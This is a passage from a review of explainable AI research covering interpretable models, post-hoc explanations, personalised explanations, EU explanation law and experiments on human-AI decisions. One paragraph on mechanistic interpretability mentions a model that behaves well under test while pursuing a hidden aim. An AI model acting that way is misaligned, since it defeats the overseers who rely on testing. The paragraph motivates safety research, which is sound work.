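3. Agreement may emerge from practice, as it did in deep learning, where working methods came before theory. They reply that deep learning had a clear signal of progress, because predictions on shared benchmarks kept improving, and explainable AI has none.

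The last reply is the most persuasive, but it suggests that the field could make do with an agreed measure of success and leave the definitions until later. Srinivas (2026), a lead author of the joint paper, comes close to this view in his personal account of it, *Explainability Research Must Focus on Foundations rather than Ad hoc Methods*. He writes that he is not sure whether researchers can do anything new with their explanation tools, and he hopes for an equivalent of the ImageNet challenge, which gave computer vision a measure of progress that everyone accepted. The joint paper does not advocate a single universal benchmark, because tasks and users vary too much. A separate benchmark for each common task might fit both positions, although researchers would still have to agree on the tasks.

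The blog post *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?* argues that dozens of position papers have tried to say what the field lacks, often without enough detail for researchers to know when they have fixed it. It also argues that researchers now test explanations against every criterion they can think of, whatever the task. In *What Does Evaluation of Explainable Artificial Intelligence Actually Tell Us?*, Sokol and Vogt (2024) consider user testing indispensable, but argue that researchers adopted it so quickly and with so little groundwork that the results are hard to compare.

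### Models that people can read

Rudin would avoid most of these problems by not explaining opaque models, at least where decisions have serious consequences. She argues that explanations "must be wrong", because an explanation that captured everything a model computes would be the model, and nobody would need the original. An explanation simpler than the model must therefore be inaccurate somewhere. If it agrees with the model in 90% of cases, it is wrong in the other 10%, and a user who cannot tell which ones has no good reason to trust it in any particular case.

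An explanation can match a model's outputs while using different features, so agreement between the two is not enough. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use in decisions about bail and parole. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a simple formula to COMPAS scores. The formula depended on race, and they concluded that COMPAS did too. Rudin argues that this did not follow, because age and criminal history are correlated with race, so a formula that includes race can imitate a score that doesn't use it.

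Other explanations leave out too much. For one picture, the saliency maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" looked almost the same. They showed which part of the picture the network relied on, but not why that part suggested a dog.

Her argument also depends on readable models being accurate enough. She disputes the common belief that they must be less accurate than opaque ones, particularly for data in tables with meaningful columns, such as loan or medical records. When she worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the choice of algorithm changed performance on a fixed dataset by 1% at most. Using readable models improved performance much more, because the team could find and correct faults in the data.

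Her most striking comparison is between COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors, and a model with three rules. The simpler model predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three. The two made correct and mistaken predictions at similar rates on data from Broward County, Florida. COMPAS's longer form also gives people more chances to make mistakes. If clerks mistype 1% of entries independently, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one error.

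A computer found the three rules by minimising

share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

where λ is the price of an extra rule. If λ is 0.01, the computer adds a rule only when doing so corrects at least 1% of the cases. Checking every possible list of rules would take far too long, but the algorithm, called CORELS, uses mathematical results to discard most of them unexamined, and it solved the Florida problem in under a minute.

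Rudin accepts that readable models often take more computing and more expert time to build. They are also hard to sell, since a customer who has seen the model's rules doesn't need to pay for each prediction. She therefore suggests that governments could ban opaque models from certain high-stakes decisions whenever a readable model performs equally well. A weaker policy would require anyone introducing an opaque model to report how accurate the readable alternatives are.

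*Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022) supports her view for cases where the giver and the recipient of an explanation have opposing interests. It argues that a complicated model has no single true reason for a decision, which makes an explanation hard to contest. A lender that can get several sets of SHAP scores for the same refusal, all by defensible methods, could give the applicant the set that looks best in court.

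### In defence of post-hoc explanations

The strongest reply to Rudin is that post-hoc explanations can be useful even though they are approximate. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) observes that people rely on human experts' explanations even though these often do not match how the experts reached their judgements. Scientists also learn from models that are literally false. The paper argues that doctors need a functional understanding of the system, which includes being able to predict how its output would change if the patient's data changed. It cites an experiment by Wang and Yin in which post-hoc explanations improved people's ability to do this.

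They also argue that one remedy need not solve the whole problem. A hospital can combine an imperfect explanation with evidence about the system's reliability, its training data, and its developers' efforts to avoid bias.

The comparison with science is weaker than it seems, because a physicist who ignores friction knows that she has ignored it and can estimate the error, while a doctor looking at a saliency map usually has no such estimate. The reply works best for explanations that someone has tested on similar cases, which fits Jacovi and Goldberg's proposal to measure how faithful a method is for particular models and inputs.

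The claim that explanations must be wrong has another gap. Rudin uses "explanation" to mean a second model that imitates the first, and her reasoning is sound for those models but not for every post-hoc explanation. The statement that the loan applicant would have scored 0.50 with a debt of £14,000 is exactly true of the lender's model, and the lender can confirm it by running the model again. Rudin's separate objection to counterfactuals, that the smallest change differs from person to person and may depend on circumstances missing from the data, concerns their usefulness rather than their truth.

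Jacovi and Goldberg add that a model is not readable just because its designers say so, and they would test such claims in the same way as any post-hoc method. For example, many researchers treated attention weights, which indicate how much a language network draws on each word, as a built-in explanation until experiments cast doubt on their faithfulness.

The argument for readable models is strongest for tables of meaningful data and weakest for large language models, which have no known readable version. Moshkovitz and colleagues, including Rudin, prefer readable models wherever they are feasible. Some researchers are trying to build readable language models around concepts that people can understand.

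### Study the internals and automate the work

Mechanistic interpretability works with existing models. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe a gap between what models can do and what anyone knows about how they do it, and warn that it may widen as models grow. Their main concern is safety. Developers mostly check a model by observing its behaviour, for instance by trying to provoke harmful answers. These checks can miss a model that behaves well under test while pursuing some other aim, because its answers would look the same as those of a model with no such aim. Its internal computations might differ, so researchers want to examine them.

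The first users of this work are researchers and auditors. They can spend weeks studying one mechanism and running experiments on it, so an explanation that would confuse a loan applicant may suit them well. If they find a fault and the developer corrects it, the applicant can benefit without ever seeing an explanation.

The obstacle is the labour of examining models by hand. Barez and colleagues recount that early researchers inspected neurons one at a time and reported what each seemed to respond to. By mid-2024, sparse autoencoders could extract features from models with billions of parameters, and they produced far more features than people could examine. One answer is to have AI systems examine the features, for example by labelling them. Barez and colleagues treat this automation as one of six directions for the field. Another is to have models interpret themselves.

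This view assumes that the internals contain parts people can understand, that AI systems can describe those parts correctly, and that the descriptions help someone make the model safer. Each assumption is open to doubt. An AI system's label for a feature may be plausible but wrong, which is the problem Jacovi and Goldberg raised, and there would be too many explanations for anyone to check individually. Barez and colleagues propose guardrails for automated work and procedures for validating models' self-reports. They also warn that partial understanding can create false confidence, and say it is unclear whether present methods suit the failures that behavioural tests miss. Moshkovitz and colleagues cite experiments in which sparse autoencoders did worse than simpler techniques at steering a model's behaviour.

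### Where the views agree

These views differ less than their slogans suggest. Moshkovitz and colleagues put definitions first, but they also say that explanations are valuable only if users can understand and act on them. They want more user studies and more collaboration with researchers who know how to run them. They would measure whether people perform a task better with an explanation, not whether they find it satisfying, which addresses most of the concern about explanations that are plausible but false.

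Their exemption for research on model internals covers only work whose main aim is scientific understanding. A claim that a technique from such work will help auditors is a claim about users, so it needs testing.

Users-first researchers also make concessions. Miller and colleagues, for example, accept proxy studies. Moshkovitz and colleagues allow that even faithfulness may be unnecessary if an explanation's only purpose is to help someone decide whether to rely on a particular answer. A system like the one Jacovi and Goldberg imagined, which highlights punctuation whenever the model is wrong, would be acceptable for that purpose but dangerous for an auditor.

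### Five questions

What remains in dispute is mostly a matter of fact, and comes down to five questions.

1. Does tailoring help? If explanations have to fit the people who receive them, loan officers and applicants should each do better with their own version than with one good explanation for everybody. Tailoring could also make things worse, by telling people what they expect to hear.
2. Do explanations help the people who use them? The comparison that matters is with the same people seeing the model's output alone. Hatherley and colleagues cite experiments in which explanations improved decisions, but also acknowledge others in which people and AI together did worse with explanations than without.
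3. Can cheaper tests replace people? Computed measures and proxy tasks would save a great deal of money and expert time if they predicted how real users perform. If they don't, much of the field has been optimising the wrong thing.
4. Do methods survive scale? A technique that works on a small network may become too expensive on a large one, or may still run but explain only a small part of what the model does. The plan to study internals depends on the answer more than the other views do.
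5. Should explainability be built in? This depends on how much accuracy and effort a readable model costs for a given kind of data, and on whether people really understand it once they have it.

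## Whether fitting explanations to the user helps

Supporters of tailoring explanations to the people who receive them often run three claims together:

- People in different roles need different content.
- Personal traits, such as age or personality, predict which explanation will work for someone.
- A system that adapts by itself does better than one that lets people choose.

Any of these could be true while the others are false, and the evidence for them is uneven.

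### How a system tailors an explanation

A designer has three decisions to make.

1. What to model about the user. Common choices are role, expertise, goal, personality and current knowledge.
2. How to find it out. The system can ask, or infer the answer from what people type and click. It can also let them question it, which requires much less modelling because they show what they want to know.
3. What to change. Giving a loan applicant a counterfactual and an auditor attributions for thousands of loans is a change of content. The level of detail, the form (a chart, a paragraph, a voice) and the timing can also vary.

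Programmers were already fitting explanations to users in the 1980s, when expert systems reasoned with rules that specialists had written. *Is Passive Expertise-Based Personalization Enough?* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a 1987 program, the Berkeley Unix Consultant, which answered questions about the Unix operating system. It estimated a user's expertise from what the user seemed to know, and added examples for novices.

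TAILOR, a program Cécile Paris described in *Tailoring Object Descriptions to a User's Level of Expertise* (1988), adapted the kind of information it gave to the user, not just the number of examples. Paris had compared encyclopaedia entries and found that those for adults mostly described an object's parts, while those for children mostly traced how it worked. TAILOR followed the same pattern when describing devices such as telephones, and could mix the two approaches for a reader who knew some parts but not others. It drew on facts that people had entered by hand, so it could omit information but not invent it.

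### Rewriting by language model

A language model can rewrite one technical explanation for any number of readers. This avoids most of the work that TAILOR required but loses TAILOR's protection against made-up content. In *PONTE*, Vineis, Silvestri and colleagues (2026) try to restore some of that protection by checking each text before anyone reads it.

The PONTE system starts from a model's prediction, its SHAP scores and a counterfactual. It represents the reader with four settings between 0 and 1: how technical the text should be, how wordy it should be, how deeply it should analyse how factors interact, and how much advice it should give on what to do next. It then works in a loop.

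1. The system takes its initial settings from a typical member of the reader's role, such as a patient or a clinician.
2. A language model writes the explanation to fit those settings and puts a tag around every number. It can also draw on a library of medical papers or financial regulations to support broader claims.
3. An ordinary program compares the tagged numbers with the originals and checks that the text mentions every feature the counterfactual changes.
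4. A language model scores the text on the four settings. If the text fails this check or the previous one, the system sends it back with a note of what was wrong, up to ten times.
5. The reader comments in plain words. A language model turns the comment into a change between -1 and 1 for each setting, and the system adds 0.2 times that change.

Suppose a reader whose technicality setting is 0.8 complains that there are too many numbers. If the language model translates this as -1, the setting falls to 0.6. One comment can move a setting by at most 0.2, so going from 0.8 to 0.2 takes at least three rounds.

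Vineis and colleagues compared this loop with a single pass by the same language models, using predictions of diabetes and loan default. The single pass got the numbers right in 96–99% of texts, and the loop raised this to 100%. The share of texts that mentioned every changed feature rose from 80–95% to 97–99%. Style improved most. One model's diabetes texts met the style target 39% of the time without the loop and 94% with it. Much of this improvement follows from the design, because PONTE rewrites a text until it passes the same tests that are later used to score it.

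In the small human tests of PONTE, seventeen people played the part of a patient, clinician, loan applicant or bank officer and rated the style of the texts. Their ratings mostly agreed with the intended settings. Three others played similar parts and gave feedback, and when the system reached the right settings for them, it took about two rounds. The tests show that PONTE can control style, but they don't show whether the right style helps users, because no one made a decision using the explanations.

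### What the checks can miss

The automatic check covers only tagged numbers and the names of changed features, so a text can pass it and still contain false statements. A letter to the loan applicant might correctly report that her two years in the job lowered her score by 0.08, then add that the model regards people who change jobs as unreliable, which nothing in the SHAP scores supports.

PONTE's library is meant to keep such additions accurate. Vineis and colleagues assessed this only indirectly, through readers' ratings of clarity and logical consistency, which measure plausibility. Even a well-supported claim can mislead, because a paper showing a link between changing jobs and missing repayments would not show that the model being explained had learned that link.

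*MetaExplainer* (Chari, Seneviratne and colleagues, 2025) chooses the type of explanation to suit the user's question. A language model turns the question into a formal query, the system runs a suitable method, such as SHAP for a question about why one outcome is more likely than another, and a language model writes up the result. Chari and colleagues used an automated measure to score 170 of these texts for faithfulness to the material supplied, and the score was 25%. The 70% faithfulness reported in their abstract describes the underlying explanation methods, not the final text.

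More than 90% of the 20 people who tried MetaExplainer nevertheless responded positively to questions about trust and curiosity. The participants were students and researchers who worked with AI, so they should have been better able than most to notice a problem. The automated measure may be inaccurate, but high approval with low measured faithfulness is the outcome Jacovi and Goldberg warned about.

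Some researchers would accept explanations that are less closely tied to the model. Meske, Brenne and colleagues (2026) argue in *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* that a practitioner needs to know why a recommendation makes sense, which differs from knowing how the algorithm arrived at it. They interviewed six nursing staff in German home care and six AI experts. In their approach, a nurse considering a change of dose would get reasons based on medicine and the patient's circumstances instead of a list of SHAP scores, and the explanation could also suit her qualifications and language.

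Such an explanation could be plausible but unfaithful. A fluent medical rationale for a wrong dose would hide the error from the nurse. Meske and colleagues acknowledge that explanations must stay faithful and medically valid, and that someone must be responsible when they are not. A safer design would label medical background separately from the account of what the model computed.

### Whether different roles need different content

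One reason to fit explanations to the user is that audiences differ in what they can do with them. Sovrano, Vitali and Palmirani (2021) also argue, in *Making Things Explainable vs Explaining*, that in a complicated case an explanation short enough for everyone to read will omit something that somebody needs, while one that omits nothing will be too long to search. They compare the long version to hundreds of hours of security footage when an investigator needs only the three seconds that show the suspect.

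This shows that one short explanation can't serve every purpose, but not that the versions designers write for each role are the right ones. To test that, researchers would have to give every version to every group and see whether each group did best with its own.

Szymanski, Millecamp and Verbert came fairly close to this design in *Visual, Textual or Hybrid* (2021). They gave experts and lay users visual and textual explanations of a model's predictions and measured how well each group understood them. The groups differed strongly. Lay users preferred the visual explanations but understood them significantly less well than the textual ones. When the researchers combined the two forms, lay users understood the result better than the visual version alone and found it no harder to use. Expertise therefore mattered, but the researchers addressed the difference by improving the explanation in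 a way that both groups could use.

Other experiments test whether explanations hinder people who are already skilled at a task. Fernandes and Sardinha (2026), in *Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration*, summarise a study by Paleja and colleagues in which people worked with an AI assistant in Minecraft. Novices did better when the assistant reported what it was doing, but not when it showed them its full decision tree. Experts did worse with explanations, perhaps because reading them interrupted the work. Paleja and colleagues classified people as novices or experts afterwards, by how well they had played, which is less reliable than measuring expertise beforehand.

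Fernandes and Sardinha ran their own experiment with a cooking game, in which a person and a learned agent make soup in a shared kitchen. They assigned 38 people at random to an agent that gave no explanations, one that displayed them as text, or one that spoke them. In a typical message, the agent stated its next task. Constant messages had overwhelmed players in a pilot, so the agent sent messages only at useful moments, such as when it and the player were in each other's way, and at most once every six seconds.

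| | No explanations (14 people) | Text or speech (24 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 125 | 114 |
| Average improvement per session | 4.6 points | 9.3 points |

Neither difference was statistically significant (p = 0.136 for the score and 0.087 for the improvement), and the experiment was only large enough to detect large effects. The participants were mostly experienced players, who rated their familiarity with video games at 8.1 out of 10 on average. The lower score therefore fits the idea that explanations hinder experts, but testing that idea would have required a group of novices. The faster improvement, however, suggests that explanations might have helped in a longer game.

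The results were clearer on the form of the messages. People who heard the messages felt less of a bond with the agent (3.2 on a seven-point scale) than those who read them (4.3) or got none (4.7). Fernandes and Sardinha suggest that a voice leads people to expect an agent to do what it says, but this agent chose its task again at every moment. One participant who read the messages noticed it announcing one task and then doing another. If this explanation is right, the voice mainly exposed a fault in the content, and switching from speech to text would hide the fault without correcting it.

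There is good evidence that fitting explanations to the user helps when users' roles involve different actions. There is weaker evidence that experts and novices in the same role need separate explanations, because the experiments are small and a single improved explanation sometimes works for both.

### Whether personal traits predict what works

The best-known evidence for this claim comes from *Toward Personalized XAI* (Conati, Barral and colleagues, 2021), a study of students learning an algorithm with practice software that offered hints. One group could ask why the software had given a particular hint, and a control group could not. The explanations made students trust the hints more and find them more useful. How much students used the explanations and how much they learned varied with their reading proficiency, conscientiousness and need for cognition (how much a person enjoys effortful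 thinking).

Bahel, Sriram and Conati (2024) acted on this finding in *Personalizing Explanations of AI-driven Hints to Users' Cognitive Abilities*. They redesigned the explanations for students low in conscientiousness and need for cognition, who tended not to look at explanations but benefited when they did. The redesign significantly increased these students' use of the explanations, their understanding of the hints and their learning. This is stronger evidence than a correlation, because the researchers changed the explanation and measured the result. But a redesign that gets reluctant students to read explanations may also help other students, in which case the software could offer it to everyone without a personality test.

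Nimmo, Constantinides and colleagues (2024), in *User Characteristics in Explainable AI*, found much less. They recruited 149 people online to spend 20 minutes checking comments that a classifier had labelled toxic or non-toxic. For each comment, the screen highlighted the ten words that LIME ranked as most important. The researchers compared each person's age, gender, experience with AI and five personality traits with how much that person used the system, trusted it and thought they understood it, and with how well they did on a test of understanding.

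Only age and openness to new ideas predicted actual understanding, with older and more open participants scoring lower. Each additional ten years of age was associated with a score about 0.6 points lower out of 15. Age and the five personality traits together accounted for about 11% of the variation in scores. The openness result is doubtful because it passed the usual 5% threshold only modestly (p = 0.026), and with eight characteristics and four outcomes, one or two of the 32 possible relationships would probably pass by chance.

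Nimmo and colleagues conclude that lay users may be more alike than different, and question whether personalisation by fine-grained traits is worth pursuing. But most of their participants had little experience with AI, so the experiment could hardly have detected an effect of expertise. The explanations were also simple. In one comment, a single insult had a weight of 0.829 and the next word a weight of 0.030. Almost anyone could see which word had made the difference, so personality could have had little effect.

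Everyone in the study also saw the same kind of explanation, so it did not test tailoring. Tailoring needs a trait that predicts which explanation suits a person, and a trait that predicts scores on one explanation may not do that. If older people would have scored slightly lower with any explanation, knowing a user's age would not help a designer choose an explanation. The study is still a good reason to doubt that traits matter much for simple explanations.

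Culture is a more plausible source of differences, though researchers have studied it less. *Cultural Bias in Explainable AI Research* (Peters and Carman, 2024) reviews psychological experiments on how people explain behaviour. Participants in the United States tended to explain an action by the person's beliefs or character, while participants in countries such as India, Korea and China more often cited roles, social norms or circumstances. For example, one observer might say a man robbed a bank because he was greedy, and another because he was in economic hardship.

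Peters and Carman argue that explainable AI systems mostly explain their outputs by citing internal states, such as beliefs, rather than outside circumstances. For example, one tutoring program told students that it "thinks" their level matches an exercise. It could instead have said that the exercise had suited most other students at that level. Most of the 206 user studies they reviewed sampled only Western populations, ignored cultural variation and drew conclusions about people in general.

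Peters and Carman also say that, as far as they know, nobody has tested whether people from different cultures react differently to these two styles when the explanation concerns an AI system. People may explain a machine's actions differently from a bank robber's. Individuals within a country also vary a great deal, and Peters and Carman warn against stereotyping. Their review gives designers a reason to test explanations in more countries, but not yet to choose them by nationality.

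### Whether automatic adaptation beats letting people choose

An automatic system has to guess something about the user correctly and then respond in a way that helps. Li and colleagues tested the second step by telling the system the user's level of expertise in advance. They used a company's AI assistant that answers questions about a software product. Its answers don't explain a model's predictions, but the problem of explaining things to novices and experts is similar. The personalised version gave novices simpler words, more detail and step-by-step directions, and gave experts short answers with more jargon.

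Each participant took two ten-minute tests of eight questions, one with the ordinary assistant and one with the personalised version. The 13 people in the analysis scored as follows on the questions where they had used the assistant.

| Group | Ordinary assistant | Personalised assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Novices (5) | 49.2% | 56.0% |
| Intermediates (4) | 56.3% | 51.3% |
| Experts (4) | 68.3% | 74.2% |
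| Everyone | 58.1% | 62.0% |

Even if everyone had used the assistant for all eight questions, the overall difference would be about four more correct answers among 13 people. Participants rated the personalised version as slightly more helpful but harder to understand and more mentally demanding. Li and colleagues suspect novices had no time to read the longer answers. When four of the novices later compared pairs of answers without a time limit, they preferred the personalised one about 80% of the time. The same person can therefore want different explanations at different times, which a fixed label such as "novice" cannot capture.

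Guessing expertise from behaviour may be harder still. In 1,198 earlier queries from company staff, experts wrote longer questions with more jargon than intermediate users did. In the test, novices used more jargon than experts and wrote longer queries, averaging 20 words compared with 11, because they often copied the wording of the exam questions. A system trained on the earlier queries would have classified many novices as experts and given them the short, technical answers. Li and colleagues conclude that users should have some control, such as a switch for the length of answers.

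Vázquez, Evangelidis and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Prompt*, take automatic adaptation further with a prototype called COMPASS, which explains work plans for teams of robots and people. It treats the user's attention and understanding as hidden quantities that it can only estimate. It then chooses between two levels of detail, two tones and three formats, and puts the choices into the instructions for a language model. For each option it estimates the probability r that users with a given profile will accept the explanation:

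r = (acceptances + 1) / (acceptances + rejections + 2)

COMPASS values an option at 5 + κ × 15 × r^0.88, where κ is 1 if the option suits the user's estimated mental state, 0.75 if it partly does and 0.5 if it does not. In a demonstration, AI experts had accepted paragraph explanations 29 times and rejected them 8 times, so r was 0.77 and the option's value was at most 16.9. When the totals reached 34 acceptances and 57 rejections, r was 0.38 and the value was at most 11.3, and COMPASS switched to a step-by-step list. It switched again, to a few bullet points, when its estimate of the user's attention fell at the end of a working day.

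This scheme learns what people accept, which may differ from what they understand. It also needs a separate program to estimate attention, and Vázquez and colleagues assume one will be available.

To test whether the tailoring was even recognisable, five computer scientists read 72 explanations and tried to tell whether each was for AI experts, experts in a field such as finance, or non-experts. They were right 49.8% of the time for plans about a construction site and 62.4% for plans about a farm, compared with 33% for guessing, but only 23% for the farm explanations aimed at non-experts. Many of the explanations kept technical terms such as "Pareto optimality" regardless of the intended reader.

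The researchers varied tone and detail independently of the reader, so some explanations for non-experts were deliberately formal and detailed. This made the test harder than necessary. Still, telling a language model that the reader was a non-expert was clearly not enough to make it write the way a person would for a non-expert.

Vázquez and colleagues also let people choose. Thirty-two participants rated an explanation designed for their profile, picked their own level of detail, tone and format, and rated the new version. The chosen version did better on balance. In 192 pairs of ratings across both scenarios, it scored higher in 85, the same in 54 and lower in 53 (28%), even though people had received what they asked for. Everyone saw the chosen version second, so some of the change may have come from familiarity with the plan.

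People's choices can also be poor guides to what will help them. Szymanski's lay users preferred the form they understood less well, and in Nimmo's study, how well people thought they understood the system had almost no correlation (0.014) with how well they did. In *Towards Balancing Preference and Performance through Adaptive Personalized Explainability*, Silva, Tambwekar and colleagues (2024) found a similar mismatch with a simulated self-driving car. They then built a system that accounted for both what each person liked and what they performed well with, and it improved performance. This is the best support for automatic adaptation, and the system worked by measuring how people performed instead of guessing what would help them from their role or personality.

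Sovrano and colleagues argue for leaving users in charge, because only the user knows what the explanation is for, and may not know until they start using it. The refused applicant might begin by asking what she should change, then realise that the lender has recorded her debt wrongly and ask about that instead, which no profile would have predicted. A reasonable compromise is to start with a version designed for the person's role and let them ask for something else. This seems safer than fully automatic adaptation, but a study comparing the two would need to measure decisions or understanding as well as satisfaction.

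### Why tailoring is rare

Researchers do not agree on what a model of the user should contain. PONTE uses four settings for style, COMPASS uses a profile with estimates of attention and understanding, Li and colleagues used expertise in each part of a product, and Conati's group used personality and cognitive traits. A result for one model is weak evidence about the others, so findings do not accumulate.

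Testing tailored explanations also takes many more participants. Vázquez and colleagues used three profiles, two levels of detail, two tones and three formats, for a total of 36 versions of every explanation. Showing each version to 20 people would take 720 participants if nobody saw more than one. PONTE's four settings produce 81 combinations even if each has only three levels. Most papers on explanation methods do not test even one version on people.

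Privacy is another obstacle. A system that adapts to personality has to give users a questionnaire or infer their traits, and one that estimates attention may use eye-tracking or heart rate. A loan applicant should not have to reveal more about herself to learn why the lender refused her. The lender could also misuse her profile to choose an explanation that discourages her from complaining instead of one that helps her understand the decision.

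### The legal duty to explain

European law gives companies a reason to tailor explanations, at least enough for the recipient to understand them. Articles 13 to 15 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main law on personal data, entitle people subject to certain fully automated decisions to meaningful information about the logic involved. Article 22 lets them contest such a decision and ask for a human to intervene. Sovrano and colleagues note that lawyers disagreed about whether this entitled people to an explanation of their own case. A right to one appears in Recital 71, which guides interpretation, but not in Article 22. An expert group set up by the European Commission went further and recommended adapting explanations to the expertise of the person concerned.

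The EU's Court of Justice settled part of the dispute in February 2025, in a case about a credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. It held that a company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied in a form the person can understand, and that handing over a complex formula is not enough. It suggested that the company might meet this requirement by saying how different personal data would have changed the result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation.

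Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the part an AI system played in a decision and the decision's main elements. The right covers decisions based on the output of most types of AI system that the Act lists as high-risk, including credit scoring, if they have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The article does not require explanations to vary with the person's personality or level of expertise.

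Article 86 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that amendments in force since 27 July had postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date applies to listed uses such as credit scoring. Article 86's date appears unchanged because it is in a different chapter from those duties, but it depends on the postponed chapter's definition of a high-risk system. Until December 2027, a refused applicant would have a stronger case under the GDPR than under Article 86.

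## Whether explanations help the people who use them

European law gives some rejected applicants a right to an explanation, whether or not it helps them. Lenders that show explanations to their loan officers usually want to improve the officers' decisions, and experiments can test whether the explanations do so.

### What to compare

Suppose the lender takes 100 past loans whose outcomes it knows and asks its officers to say which borrowers repaid. Officers working alone get 70 right, and the model alone gets 60. Officers who see the model's prediction get 78, and officers who see the prediction with an explanation get 79.

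Of the nine extra correct answers compared with officers working alone, only one is due to the explanations. The lender should also compare 79 with the better of the officers' 70 and the model's 60. If the model alone had scored 85, the lender would have made better decisions by using it without the officers. Researchers call it complementary performance when a person and an AI together do better than either alone.

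The effect of the explanations may not show in the totals. Ideally, explanations would lead to appropriate reliance: following the AI when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong. In this example, they made officers follow the model more often whether it was right or wrong.

| What officers saw | Followed the model when it was right (60 loans) | Followed it when it was wrong (40 loans) | Correct decisions |
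|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction | 54 (90%) | 16 (40%) | 54 + 24 = 78 |
| Prediction and explanation | 57 (95%) | 18 (45%) | 57 + 22 = 79 |

Agreement rose by five percentage points in each column. The officers gained three correct decisions and lost two, so their accuracy hardly changed. For any yes-or-no decision, if the AI is right in a share *a* of cases and agreement rises by *d* whether it is right or wrong,

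change in accuracy = d × a − d × (1 − a) = d × (2a − 1)

When people choose between two answers with advice from an AI that is right 60% of the time, explanations that make them agree with it five percentage points more often, whether it is right or wrong, raise their accuracy by one point. If the AI is right 90% of the time, the same rise in agreement adds four points, although the explanations have not helped anyone spot an error. An experiment that pairs people with a very accurate AI can therefore make almost any explanation look useful.

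Many early experiments did this. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, collected studies that had reported better decisions with explanations. In nearly all of them, the AI would have done better still without the person. Three of the tasks had these accuracies:

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 51.1% | 87.0% | 74.6% |
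| Predicting a person's income bracket | 65% | 75% | 73% |
| Judging the nutrition in a meal | 46% | 75% | 74% |

### Readable models and apartment prices

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether people make better use of a model when it is interpretable. In four experiments, 3,800 people recruited through Mechanical Turk estimated apartment prices on New York's Upper West Side with a model's help.

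The first experiment randomly assigned 1,250 people to five groups. Two groups saw the model's formula, one with two features (bathrooms and floor area) and the other with eight. Two more groups had the same models but saw only the predicted price. The fifth group had no model. The researchers chose apartments for which the two models gave almost identical predictions, so any difference between the groups came from how the model looked.

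For each apartment, people first guessed what the model would predict, then saw its prediction and estimated the price themselves. As expected, people who saw the two-feature formula were best at guessing the model's output. But they did not follow its predictions any more closely than people who had the eight-feature model with its formula hidden. Following the model more closely would have made their estimates more accurate. According to Bansal and colleagues' summary of the study, the average error was $331,000 for people working alone, $232,000 for people using the model, and $200,000 for the model itself.

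The last apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula added $350,000 for every bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, so its price was far too high. People who could see the formula corrected this price less than people who could not. The result was the same in a second experiment, in which 750 people saw prices scaled down to typical US levels.

The third experiment found no such harm. Its 1,000 participants estimated all the prices before they knew there was a model, then revised them. The researchers measured how far each person moved towards the model:

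weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| ÷ |model's prediction − first estimate|

Someone who guessed $900,000, saw a prediction of $1.1 million and settled on $1 million would score 0.5. The average score was about the same for the readable two-feature model and the hidden eight-feature one.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the numbers in the formula had distracted people from the odd apartments, and that making an estimate first had led them to look at the apartments carefully. In the fourth experiment, they warned some of the 800 participants that an apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. People who saw the warning corrected the model more. Without the warning, participants who could see the formula still did worse than those who could not, but with it the difference was no longer significant.

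This complicates the case for readable models, since people could see the cause of the error and still missed it. But the researchers had designed the odd apartments by reading the same formula and noticing how much it added to the price for bathrooms. A readable model may therefore be more useful to an auditor looking for faults than to someone pricing an apartment. Bansal and colleagues cite a medical example in which experts examining a readable model suspected that it had learned a spurious link between asthma and a lower risk of dying from pneumonia.

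### When people and the AI are equally good

Bansal and colleagues chose examples on which the AI was about as accurate as an average person, so that people and the AI could correct each other's mistakes. They recruited 1,626 people on Mechanical Turk. Each participant judged whether 50 beer reviews or 50 book reviews were positive, or answered 20 questions from a law-school admission test. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the law-school questions. Participants judging reviews earned a bonus if they were right more than 90% of the time, which they could not achieve by copying the AI.

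One group worked alone, and another saw the AI's answer and how confident it was. The remaining groups also saw one of several explanations:

- The reasons for the AI's answer. For reviews, these were highlighted words chosen by LIME. For the law-school questions, they were short arguments written by a person.
- The reasons for the AI's answer and for the next most likely one.
- An adaptive version, which gave reasons for both answers only when the AI's confidence was low.

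People working with the AI did better on all three tasks than either did alone. For beer reviews, people alone scored 82%, people who saw the AI's confidence scored 89%, and people who also saw the reasons for its answer scored 88%. None of the explanations significantly improved scores on any task compared with showing the AI's confidence alone.

Seeing the AI's reasons made people more likely to agree with it, whether it was right or wrong. On beer reviews and law-school questions, this lowered their accuracy when the AI was wrong. On book reviews, though, people who saw the reasons caught more of the AI's errors than people who saw only its confidence. Most people could judge those particular reviews correctly without help, so they may have noticed the AI's mistakes and learned to distrust it.

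The confidence score is a demanding baseline because people can already use it to judge when to be careful. In the experiment, this single number, which is usually easier to produce than an explanation, worked as well. Explanations could still help people who would otherwise see only the prediction, since the experiment doesn't rule that out.

People's opinions were again a poor guide to whether explanations helped them. For the beer reviews, 70% of people who had the adaptive version with reasons chosen by a person called the AI's help useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only its confidence, but they were no more accurate. An earlier study by Kaur and others, which Bansal and colleagues cite, found that explanations could lead even data scientists to trust a model too much when deciding whether to deploy it. That study asked people to rate their trust, and Bansal and colleagues believed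 theirs was the first large experiment to show the same effect in people's decisions.

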